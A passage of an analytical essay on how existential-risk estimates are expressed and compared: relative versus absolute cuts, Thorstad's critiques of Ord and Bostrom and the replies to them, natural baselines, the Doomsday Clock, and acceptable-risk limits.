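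Engineered pathogens produce by far the largest ratio, which *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes as two orders of magnitude. These medians come from surveys before and after the tournament, and only 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey and seven the second. Between the surveys, the superforecasters' median fell by an order of magnitude while the experts' rose slightly. A fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, for example, is a large move away from the experts as a ratio but less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a reader looking only at percentage points would hardly notice it.

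The organisers themselves used ratios for nuclear risk. The Forecasting Research Institute observed that the groups' estimates differed by a factor of nearly ten on extinction but were closer on catastrophe. It suggested that the groups might disagree more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, than about the chance of nuclear conflict. In percentage points, however, the gap is larger on catastrophe (4 points) than on extinction (less than half a point).

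Ratios are better for that question. The chance of extinction is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe ends in extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe implies that this second chance is about 6.9% for the specialists and 1.9% for the superforecasters. The sevenfold gap on extinction therefore splits into a twofold disagreement about whether a nuclear catastrophe happens and a nearly fourfold disagreement about whether it ends in extinction. Subtracting the medians can't separate the two. The split still doesn't isolate nuclear winter, because famine after a war would also affect whether a tenth of humanity dies, which is the threshold for a catastrophe.

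Whether the groups converge over time also depends on the measure. For nuclear extinction by 2030, the specialists' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.001%, a ratio of 20 and a gap of 0.019 points. For extinction by 2100, the ratio falls to about 7, but the gap is 25 times as wide. Someone studying how forecasters reason would probably care about the ratio, while a government deciding how much to spend on preventing nuclear war would care more about the gap, because it determines how much the two forecasts differ in expected deaths.

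### Evidence from medicine

Doctors have to choose between the same measures. If a drug lowers the chance of a heart attack from 2% to 1%, they can say that it halves the risk or that it lowers the risk by one percentage point. In 2011, Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of how patients, the public and health professionals respond to different ways of presenting risks. The review was for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. People understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but relative figures made the same benefit seem larger and were more persuasive. The reviewers were unsure whether relative figures help people make decisions that fit their own values, and warned that these figures can mislead.

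If people respond to existential risk in the same way, "removes a tenth of the risk" will win more support than "lowers the risk by 1.7 points", but this is a guess because the review was about health. Readers may depend even more on the wording here. A patient can ask a doctor for the starting risk, but published estimates of existential risk run from 1% to 50%, so a tenth of the risk could be anything from 0.1 to 5 points. Doctors can also say that 100 people must take the drug for one of them to avoid a heart attack, but extinction risk can't be restated this way because there is only one humanity.

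A direct test would describe the same programme to two groups, giving one the relative reduction in risk and the other the reduction in percentage points, and ask both how much money the programme deserves. It would also need a third group that sees the risk before and after the programme, such as 16.7% and 15%, to find out whether any difference between the first two groups' answers disappears once people know the starting risk.

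### What a cut is worth if the danger never passes

How much good a cut does also depends on what humanity gains by surviving. Ord and Thorstad have both used a simple model in which every century carries the same risk, r, and every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The value of cutting this century's risk then follows in four steps:

1. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v. It then has a 1 − r chance of gaining a second v, a (1 − r)² chance of a third, and so on. These add up to v ÷ r.
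2. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, so before anyone acts the future is worth (1 − r) × v ÷ r.
3. Lowering this century's risk by d raises the chance of getting through it by d, which is worth d × v ÷ r.
4. Lowering the risk by a fraction f means that d = f × r. The r cancels out, and the cut is worth f × v.

If the risk is one in six, surviving this century is worth 6v, and cutting the risk by a tenth removes 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.1v. If the risk is 1%, surviving is worth 100v, and cutting the risk by a tenth removes 0.1 percentage points, which is also worth 0.1v. When the risk is higher, the same relative cut removes more percentage points but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

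A one-point cut behaves differently. It is worth 0.06v at one in six and a full v at 1%, nearly 17 times as much.

Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one more century, because the next century is just as dangerous. If 10 billion people are alive throughout each century, v is a trillion years of life, and removing a tenth of the risk is worth 100 billion years. These are large amounts, but they are tiny compared with the value people usually have in mind when they multiply a small probability by all the generations that could ever live.

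Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, concludes from results like these that each side of the debate over spending on prevention may be helping the other. People who want more spending usually argue that the risk is high, and their critics argue that it is low. But if the risk never falls, a higher risk makes cutting it by one percentage point worth less and cutting it by one-tenth worth no more.

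How much this matters depends on how spending reduces risk. If a given budget removes a fixed share of the risk, the value of prevention doesn't depend on the level of risk, but if it removes a fixed number of percentage points, prevention is more valuable when the risk is low. A fixed share seems more realistic over a wide range, since no budget can take two percentage points off a 1% risk. Thorstad also acknowledges that a lower risk might be harder to reduce, which would weaken his conclusion.

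### If the danger is temporary

Ord doesn't expect the risk to stay constant. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk falls to q per century as soon as this century ends, surviving this century is worth v ÷ q instead of v ÷ r. If q is 1 in 10,000, v ÷ q is 10,000v.

The table below gives the value of cutting this century's risk in three possible futures. In the middle row, the risk stays at its present level for ten centuries, including this one, before it falls to 1 in 10,000.

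| What happens to the risk | Cut by a tenth, from 1 in 6 | Cut by a tenth, from 1% | Cut by one point, from 1 in 6 | Cut by one point, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never falls | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.06v | 1v |
| It falls after ten centuries | 32v | 9v | 19v | 91v |
| It falls after this century | 167v | 10v | 100v | 100v |

If the danger ends with this century, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth the same whatever the risk is now, but reducing it by a tenth of its current level is worth nearly 17 times as much at one in six as at 1%. In that case, the ordinary argument that a high risk makes prevention more urgent is correct. If the danger lasts ten centuries, prevention is worth less, because humanity could survive this century and be destroyed in one of the next nine, but it is still worth far more than under a constant risk.

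Ord estimates that humanity has a five in six chance of getting through the next hundred years and about a one in two chance of eventually fulfilling its potential. These estimates imply a less extreme result than the bottom row. If nothing else changed, eliminating the risk for those hundred years would raise the chance of fulfilling that potential from 50% to 60%, and removing a tenth of the risk would raise it to 51%.

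The value of prevention therefore depends more on what happens to the risk later than on its level now. If the risk now is one in six, moving from the top row to the bottom multiplies the value of a one-tenth cut by almost 1,700. Forecasters have spent much less effort on the later risk, and almost none of the surveys and tournaments cover it.

### One century and a billion years

Thorstad applies this reasoning to a well-known calculation by Bostrom. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which would amount to 10^16 future lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would be worth at least 100 million lives (10^16 × 10^−8).

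The multiplication works only if the reduction is absolute and applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the billion years. Thorstad objects that this makes an enormous achievement look tiny. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, at a constant risk, the risk per century must be no more than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, a small error that doesn't affect his argument.) Ord's estimate for this century is about 90,000 times as high.

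The units are easy to confuse here too. *Summary*, an EA Forum post about the paper, at one point gives the required level as 1 in 100 million per century, but Thorstad's figure is per year.

Thorstad also objects that people alive now can't control risk in the distant future. Even if everyone agreed to aim for an average risk of one in a million per century, one generation that ran a one-in-ten risk would use up the allowance for 100,000 centuries. He sees this as a coordination problem among generations that can't bargain with or punish one another.

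In the simple model, with a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century leads to 5 billion lives on average, counting those lived this century. If people can lower only this century's risk, a cut of 10^−8 is therefore worth 50 lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's estimate.

Dan Keys, commenting on the blog version, rejected the assumption of a constant risk. He imagined someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. Raising the first chance from 1% to just 1.01% would raise the chance of lasting a billion years by 10^−8, without anyone needing to control what happens in later millennia.

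Keys's example is consistent, but it requires the risk to fall steeply. A 1% chance of surviving ten centuries means a risk of about 37% per century, while a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of the billion years means a risk of about one in a million per century. Thorstad replied that anyone who expects such a fall has to argue for it. If technology creates the danger, and technology keeps advancing, it isn't obvious why the danger should almost vanish.

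### Dangers that a programme leaves alone

Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1% of its level. In the version without discounting, they assumed that preventing a catastrophe would save 10^16 years of life, based on a population of 10 billion surviving for a million years. Thorstad objects that humanity might not last that long even if no engineered disease ever appeared, because the other dangers would remain and one of them could destroy it first.

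He calls the biological risk b and the total risk r. A 1% relative cut in b is an absolute cut of 0.01 × b in the total risk. If the cut lasts only for this century, it is worth 0.01 × b × v ÷ r in the model above, where v is a trillion years of life. The other dangers lower this value because they make r larger.

The table gives the lowest cost per year of life saved for each of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three ways of estimating biological risk. The second and third cost columns are based on a total risk of 20% per century, and the last is based on 1%.

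| Basis of the biological risk | Original cost | Total 20%, cut in every century | Total 20%, cut in this century only | Total 1%, cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 Oxford survey | $0.13 | $50 | $250 | $25 |
| Pathogen research | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Past attacks and wars | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 | $1,800 |

Thorstad gives $13 for the last figure in the survey row, but that would require a biological risk of 2% within a total risk of 1%. His own rule, which caps the biological risk at the total, gives $25.

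Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities, based on estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Before the corrections, biosecurity costs less than this on all three bases. After both corrections, it costs less only if the survey's estimate of biological risk is right and the total risk is low. He ignores any long-term benefits of better health, which favours biosecurity, but he also assumes that the total risk never falls, which counts against it.

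His corrections weaken the claim that biosecurity is far better than other charity more than they weaken the claim that it is worthwhile. At $250 per year of life, biosecurity would cost a small fraction of what rich countries pay for a healthy year through medical care. On the other two bases, the lowest costs after both corrections are within the $100,000 that such countries often consider reasonable, but the highest, based on pathogen research, is above $3 million.

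Thorstad's third objection is that many calculations assume future people will fill whatever space is available, whereas birth rates are already falling. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if present trends continue. He accepts that such long projections may be wrong, but even a moderate decline would reduce v.

The problem remains even if humans settle space. Thorstad discusses a model by Christian Tarsney in which humans start settling other stars within a thousand years, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending $1 million on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on health only if the later risk is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century. The superforecasters' median, converted to a yearly risk, is just below that threshold, and the tournament experts' is about six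 times as high. If the risk stayed constant, someone who trusted the experts' higher estimate would have the stronger reason to spend the money on health. Thorstad then supposes that settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on, which lowers the threshold to 0.145% per century, below both groups' medians.

### The published replies

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the EA Forum, accepts that a constant risk would make a very long future unlikely but argues that no one should be confident the risk will stay constant. Very advanced AI, for example, might protect humanity from extinction for billions of years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-total safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity, if saved from one catastrophe, would avoid all the others until it reached that safety. The value of preventing the catastrophe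 would then be 100 times lower, which makes little difference when the post starts from a figure of 10^52 people who could live in the future.

The arithmetic is right, and the argument works for much smaller numbers too. In Bostrom's scenario, a 1% chance of reaching 10^16 lives makes a one-percentage-point cut in this century's risk worth 10^12 lives. If risk stays at 20% per century, the same cut is worth 50 million lives. Even for someone who thinks a constant risk is 99% likely, nearly all of the cut's expected value should come from the remaining 1% probability they give to Bostrom's scenario.

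Joe Benton made a similar argument in a comment on the blog version, with ten dangerous centuries followed by a much safer period. He then divided the result by 20 because he was unsure of the model. If the present risk is one in six, the same discount reduces the value of a one-tenth cut in the middle row of the earlier table from 32v to 1.6v, which is still 16 times its value under a constant risk.

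Both replies succeed only if the chance of lasting safety isn't tiny, and neither gives much evidence about that chance. Thorstad's answer to Keys, that assigning a probability to a model doesn't show that the model deserves it, applies to them too. The post's figure of 10^52 lives is also far more speculative than the 10^16 in Bostrom's scenario, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds. The post gives the larger figure a 0.01% chance of being right, which still leaves 10^48 expected lives and makes almost any reduction in risk seem worth more than anything else people could do. One commenter objected that expected payoffs in ordinary life often fall as the promised reward grows, and saw no reason why astronomical rewards should be different.

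Another reply in the post doesn't depend on lasting safety. A civilisation that survived for only 10,000 years might still create enormous value, perhaps by running large numbers of happy digital minds. This reply drops the assumption that every century has the same value, v. It also makes speeding up progress more attractive relative to reducing risk, as the post acknowledges.

Another commenter thought that even if Thorstad's mathematical argument was wrong, he would still have changed the case for prevention. The original case required only a dangerous technology and a large future population. The new one also requires a technology powerful enough to eliminate nearly every other danger, which people who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to expect. For those who do, avoiding an AI catastrophe is no longer enough, because in the post's main example people also have to build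 the AI that makes humanity safe.

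## What the risk is compared with

Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years looks enormous beside his estimate of the natural risk, which is about 1,700 times smaller. The same estimate looks almost encouraging beside the risk he would expect if people made no extra effort, which is twice as high. The two comparisons are useful for different decisions, and each can mislead someone who uses it for the wrong one.

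### The natural risk

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the total natural risk can't be much higher than about 1 in 10,000 per century. A risk of one in six is about 1,667 times that figure.

Humanity's survival record provides baselines that depend less on his judgement. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the ages of our species and genus to derive upper bounds on natural extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 a year. The loosest bound comes to 0.71% over a century, and his estimate of 16.7% is about 23 times that.

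| Natural baseline | Per century | Ord's total as a multiple | Superforecasters' total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound of 1 in 14,000 a year | 0.71% | 23 | 1.8 |
| Bound of 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.11% | 145 | 11 |
| Bound of 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.011% | 1,450 | 111 |
| Ord's estimate | 0.01% | 1,667 | 128 |

The ratios in the first three rows are minimums because they use upper bounds on the natural risk. If the natural risk is a tenth of the 0.71% bound, Ord's total is 234 times as high as the natural risk instead of 23 times. The natural risk may well also be lower now than the record suggests. Ord pointed out that humans spent about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years on a single continent, and that they now live on several, grow many more kinds of crop and have better technology.

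The ratios are minimums only if the estimate of total risk is right. If Ord's one in six is ten times too high, the smallest ratio falls from 23 to 2.3. The superforecasters' 1%, which amounts to 1.3% over a full century, is only 1.8 times the loosest bound on natural risk, 0.71%. Since the total includes natural risk, a natural risk that high would leave less than 0.6% for human-made risks. The superforecasters' estimate therefore doesn't establish that human-made risks are the larger part under that bound, though it does under the other two.

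The bounds also cover only extinction, while Ord's total covers all existential catastrophes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reports that he acknowledges the argument from survival works best for extinction. Civilisation is much younger than the species, so 200,000 years of survival reveal little about how often a natural disaster would permanently end civilisation. If half of Ord's one in six were extinction, comparing extinction risk alone would halve the first three ratios.

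The ratio also depends on which risks count as natural. Ord doesn't count naturally arising pandemics, whose risk he estimates at another 1 in 10,000. Including them would double the baseline and halve the ratio to about 830.

A worse mistake is to use the frequency of a hazard as the baseline, rather than the chance that it ends humanity's potential. Koehler was surprised to read in Ord's book that the chance of a supervolcanic eruption this century is about 1 in 200. That is the chance that a volcano ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock. Ord thinks the chance that such an eruption ends humanity's potential this century is only 1 in 10,000. Comparing his one in six for total existential risk with the 1 in 200 makes it look only 33 times as high.

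The natural baseline is most useful for deciding which kind of danger deserves more attention. Ord (2015), in *Will we cause our own extinction?*, argued that human causes produce at least ten times as much extinction risk as natural ones and therefore deserve priority. He needed only a rough minimum for that argument. But a ratio can't show how large the total risk is, since ten times a risk of 1 in 10,000 is only 1 in 1,000.

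It also leaves out the expense and possible harm of reducing the risk. Astronomers have found about 95% of the roughly 920 near-Earth asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, in a search that had bipartisan support in the US Congress. The search was worth doing even though the danger was small. Ord was more cautious about supervolcanoes. Engineers have suggested ways to stop an eruption, such as piling a mountain on top of the volcano, but he worried that these might make an eruption more likely. He reasoned that when the existing risk is so low, a small chance of increasing it can outweigh the benefit.

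### One bullet or two

Ord puts existential risk at about one in three if humanity carries on with business as usual. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in a six-chamber revolver. He expects people to take one out before the trigger is pulled, and thinks they could take out both if they really tried.

One in three and one in six therefore express a single view, but two quite different expectations could connect them. People might be certain to respond well enough to halve the risk. Or they might have an even chance of eliminating it and an even chance of doing nothing extra, since

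½ × 0 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/6

A government would want to know whether he has in mind a case where the response is more or less assured, or one where the outcome depends on whether it comes. The image of removing one bullet suggests the first, but the arithmetic is consistent with both.

Ord expects a response because the two largest dangers in his table, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technologies that are still developing. He thinks that as they mature, people will see their power, and near misses will frighten governments into acting. This assumes that the near misses come before the catastrophe and that people interpret them correctly. He also believes the arguments for taking these risks seriously are strong enough to persuade most people if presented well.

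Business as usual is hard to define, though it sounds like the more neutral assumption. Koehler asked whether it meant doing nothing, and Ord agreed that it meant carrying on roughly as now. That could still mean either that effort stays at today's level or that it keeps growing at today's rate. If spending on AI safety has been doubling every few years, the two assumptions soon imply very different levels of spending. The baseline also changes over time, because work that was extra effort in 2020 may be ordinary by 2026, and a business-as-usual estimate made today would then include it.

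Ord chose one in six as his main figure because people usually take a probability to mean a best guess of what will happen. But he wrote the book partly to change how people respond, and if readers conclude that others will deal with the problem, the effort his estimate allows for might never happen. He suggested in the interview that one in three might be the better headline figure, because it is roughly the difference in risk between carrying on as usual and doing everything possible.

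A reader can't rank an estimate against others without knowing whether it assumes business as usual or allows for the expected response. Suppose a researcher publishes a figure of 25% without saying which kind it is. If it assumes business as usual, the researcher is less worried than Ord, whose comparable figure is 33%. If it allows for the expected response, the researcher is more worried than Ord, whose comparable figure is 16.7%. Ord's two figures differ by more than the tournament experts' entire estimate of extinction risk.

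The same confusion can lead people to count a programme's benefit twice. Suppose a biosecurity programme would remove three percentage points of risk. If Ord already expected governments to fund it, his estimate of one in six (16.7%) includes that benefit. Funding the programme then leaves the risk at 16.7%, and cancelling it raises the risk to 19.7%. An advocate who promises that the programme will lower the risk from 16.7% to 13.7% has subtracted the same three points twice.

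### If one danger disappeared

Ord's 10% for AI is 60% of his one in six, so a headline could reasonably say that AI accounts for 60% of existential risk. A reader might take this to mean that without AI the risk would fall by 60%, to 6.7%. If the causes are independent, it would fall slightly less. Humanity's chance of avoiding every catastrophe is 5/6, which is its chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, 0.9, multiplied by its chance of avoiding all the others. That second chance must be

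(5/6) ÷ 0.9 = 0.926

so the risk without AI would be 7.4%. The extra 0.7 points come from futures in which AI would have destroyed humanity's potential but something else would have done so anyway.

Completely solving the largest problem in Ord's table would still leave a risk nearly six times the superforecasters' total for the century.

Correlation between the causes can make the remaining risk much larger. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world turns out careless, with weak institutions and governments that ignore warnings, and an 80% chance that it turns out careful. Suppose also that the dangers are independent within each kind of world.

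| | Careless world (20%) | Careful world (80%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from anything else | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from either | 64% | 4.9% | 16.8% |

The AI risk is 10% and the total risk is about one in six, as in Ord's estimate. But removing the AI risk lowers the total only to 10%, because a world careless enough to lose control of AI would often destroy itself in another way. Making the careless world careful would lower the total to 4.9%, although no table of risk estimates lists carelessness as a risk.

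If something else would have ruined every future that AI would have ruined, removing AI would leave the total risk at one in six. If no future faced more than one danger, removing AI would lower the total to 6.7%. Both extremes are compatible with the statement that AI is 60% of the risk.

The comparison also depends on how the AI risk disappears. If nobody ever builds advanced AI, some other dangers shrink too. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), a board of experts warns that AI could help people design pathogens against which humans have no effective defence. If people build safe AI, that danger might remain, but AI might also help develop vaccines or detect outbreaks. Some harms also fit in more than one row. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* gives the example of an AI system that makes nuclear strategy less stable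 as a side effect of doing its job. Anyone removing the AI row would have to decide whether to remove the risk of a resulting nuclear war as well.

### The Doomsday Clock

People also compare the danger now with the danger in the past. The best-known attempt is the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock face on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. It first appeared in 1947 on the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin's Science and Security Board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. It was still set there in October 2026, according to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*.

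| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | The artist thought it looked good |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet thermonuclear tests |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | An arms reduction treaty and the Soviet collapse |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Nuclear weapons and climate change |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Worsening nuclear relations and inaction on climate change |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Nuclear, climate, biological and AI risks, and less cooperation |

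Until 1973 the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided alone whether to move the clock's hand. A board of 18 experts now decides. They meet twice a year and consult colleagues and a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. They don't claim to calculate a probability. Board members said they were "not in the business of forecasting", according to The Conversation's *Doomsday clock moves closer to midnight* (2015). Robert Rosner, a former chair of the board, compared the clock to a canary in a coal mine, which prompts miners to act quickly.

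The clock's setting can't be converted into a probability. The hand is now about five times as close to midnight as in 1947, but that doesn't mean the risk is five times as high, and the move from 89 seconds to 85 doesn't mean it rose by 5%. The Conversation compares the setting to the hints in a game of "warmer-colder", which give a direction without a distance, and describes it as a measure of how urgent the situation feels to the people who set it.

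The article contrasts this with a calculation from the historical record that puts the chance of nuclear war at 1.4% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.036% to 5.1%. Those figures match the result of applying Bayes' theorem to 70 years without nuclear war, if every yearly probability is assumed to be equally likely at the start. By 2026 there had been 81 such years, which lowers the estimate to 1.2%. Over those 11 additional years, the clock moved from three minutes to 85 seconds before midnight. The calculation doesn't take current events into account and must fall with every year without nuclear war, whereas the board responds mainly to events. Neither is a good measure of how the risk has changed, and the article warns that the 1.4% looks exact but depends on doubtful assumptions.

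Critics also question the direction in which the hand moves. Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, asks whether a treaty that cuts Russian and American warheads by 20% makes the world safer if North Korea is getting closer to a missile that can reach the United States. He quotes Keith Payne's observation that only nuclear testing and formal arms control seem to have moved the hand. Payne's criticism fits the early decades better than the 2026 statement, which also discusses floods, disinformation, the rise of autocracy and "mirror life" (artificial bacteria that might evade the normal controls on growth).

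Midnight originally stood for a nuclear exchange, and the board has included climate change only since 2007, so the clock's setting of two minutes to midnight did not refer to the same event in 1953 and 2018. Rachel Bronson, a former director of the Bulletin, conceded that it is much harder to say what midnight means for climate change, because a tipping point can pass years before anyone feels the effects.

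Ord judged in 2024 that climate risk had fallen since he wrote his book, while the board counted climate among the dangers that worsened in 2025. Both could be right, because Ord was asking about extreme warming that might permanently end humanity's potential. The board also considered record temperatures, droughts, heat deaths and governments abandoning climate policy.

Some critics think the clock does harm. *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of*, an essay reprinted in Scientific American (2018), argues that a ticking clock encourages despair by implying that disaster is inevitable, and that a public that feels threatened may accept a pre-emptive attack. The essay does not measure either effect.

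A simpler problem is that the hand has little room left to move. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* raised this when the clock stood at three minutes to midnight. The board has since switched to seconds, which lets it keep moving the hand but makes each move harder to interpret. Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy expert, worries that the clock loses its power so close to midnight, according to 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026). He would still keep it, because no other symbol has attracted as much attention. Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin, similarly doubted that a plain statement from scientists would reach as many people. Reaching more people is a good reason to keep the clock as a warning, but it doesn't make the clock a measurement of risk.

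### How much risk is acceptable

Engineers and regulators often judge a danger by comparing it with a limit. The limit can be a maximum probability of serious failure per year for a dam or a nuclear plant, or per hour of flight for an aircraft. Anyone applying such a limit to existential risk has to decide what to carry over.

Suppose a regulator allows a dam a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a failure that would kill 1,000 people. Applying the same probability to human extinction would allow a risk of about 1% per century. The superforecasters' estimate is only slightly above that limit, and the tournament experts' is about eight times the limit. But the dam's limit also implies an average of 0.1 deaths a year. With 8 billion people at risk, the same average would allow a yearly extinction risk of only 1 in 80 billion. Ord's estimate for natural hazards alone, 1 in 10,000 per century or about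 1 in a million per year, is about 80,000 times that. By the superforecasters' estimate, extinction risk is therefore close to the limit based on probability but far above the one based on average deaths, even without counting the future generations that extinction would prevent.

Physicists have faced this question for single projects. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* explains that an analysis by Konopinski and colleagues more or less ruled out igniting the atmosphere, but gave no probability and no way to derive one. Konopinski and colleagues also mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and recommended more work. The paper then asks whether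 people today would accept a three-in-a-million risk of global catastrophe.

With 8 billion people alive, that risk amounts to 24,000 deaths on average. It is still far below the risk humanity already faces. On Ord's figures, natural hazards pose that much risk every three years. If his one-in-six estimate for this century is spread evenly, all the dangers together pose that much about every 14 hours.

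Even for one project, it can be unclear whether the risk is below the limit. The safety analysis of the Brookhaven collider used the survival of the Moon to bound the chance of disaster over ten years of operation. The upper bounds ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on how cautious the assumptions were. A limit of three in a million falls within that range, so under the most cautious assumptions the analysis couldn't show that the collider met it. That isn't evidence that the collider exceeded the limit, because an upper bound can be far above the true risk.

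Ord's total of one in six is even harder to judge this way, because it is one person's credence, whereas inspectors can check a dam's design and compare it with dams that have failed. A regulator can also refuse to license a dam, but no regulator has that power over the total risk, which is spread across many governments, companies and laboratories. Each of them might keep within its own limit while the total stays far too high. If 1,000 laboratories each ran a yearly risk of one in a million, together they would run a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 9.5% per century.

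An article in The Conversation proposes a more modest use of limits that doesn't rely on an exact probability of nuclear war. It suggests stating openly how uncertain the risk is, comparing what is known with an acceptable level, and calling the risk "unacceptably high" if it exceeds that level. This can work even with a very wide range. The lowest figure in the article's interval is 0.036% a year, or about 1 in 2,800, so anyone who would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of nuclear war can reject the present risk without knowing where in the interval it lies.

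Someone still has to set the limit, and the people at risk have rarely had a say in it. As far as Wiblin and colleagues know, nobody told the US president that a nuclear test might burn off the oceans. People who live below a dam can at least object to it or move away, but nobody can move away from an existential risk, and most of the people who would lose by it cannot object because they have not been born.
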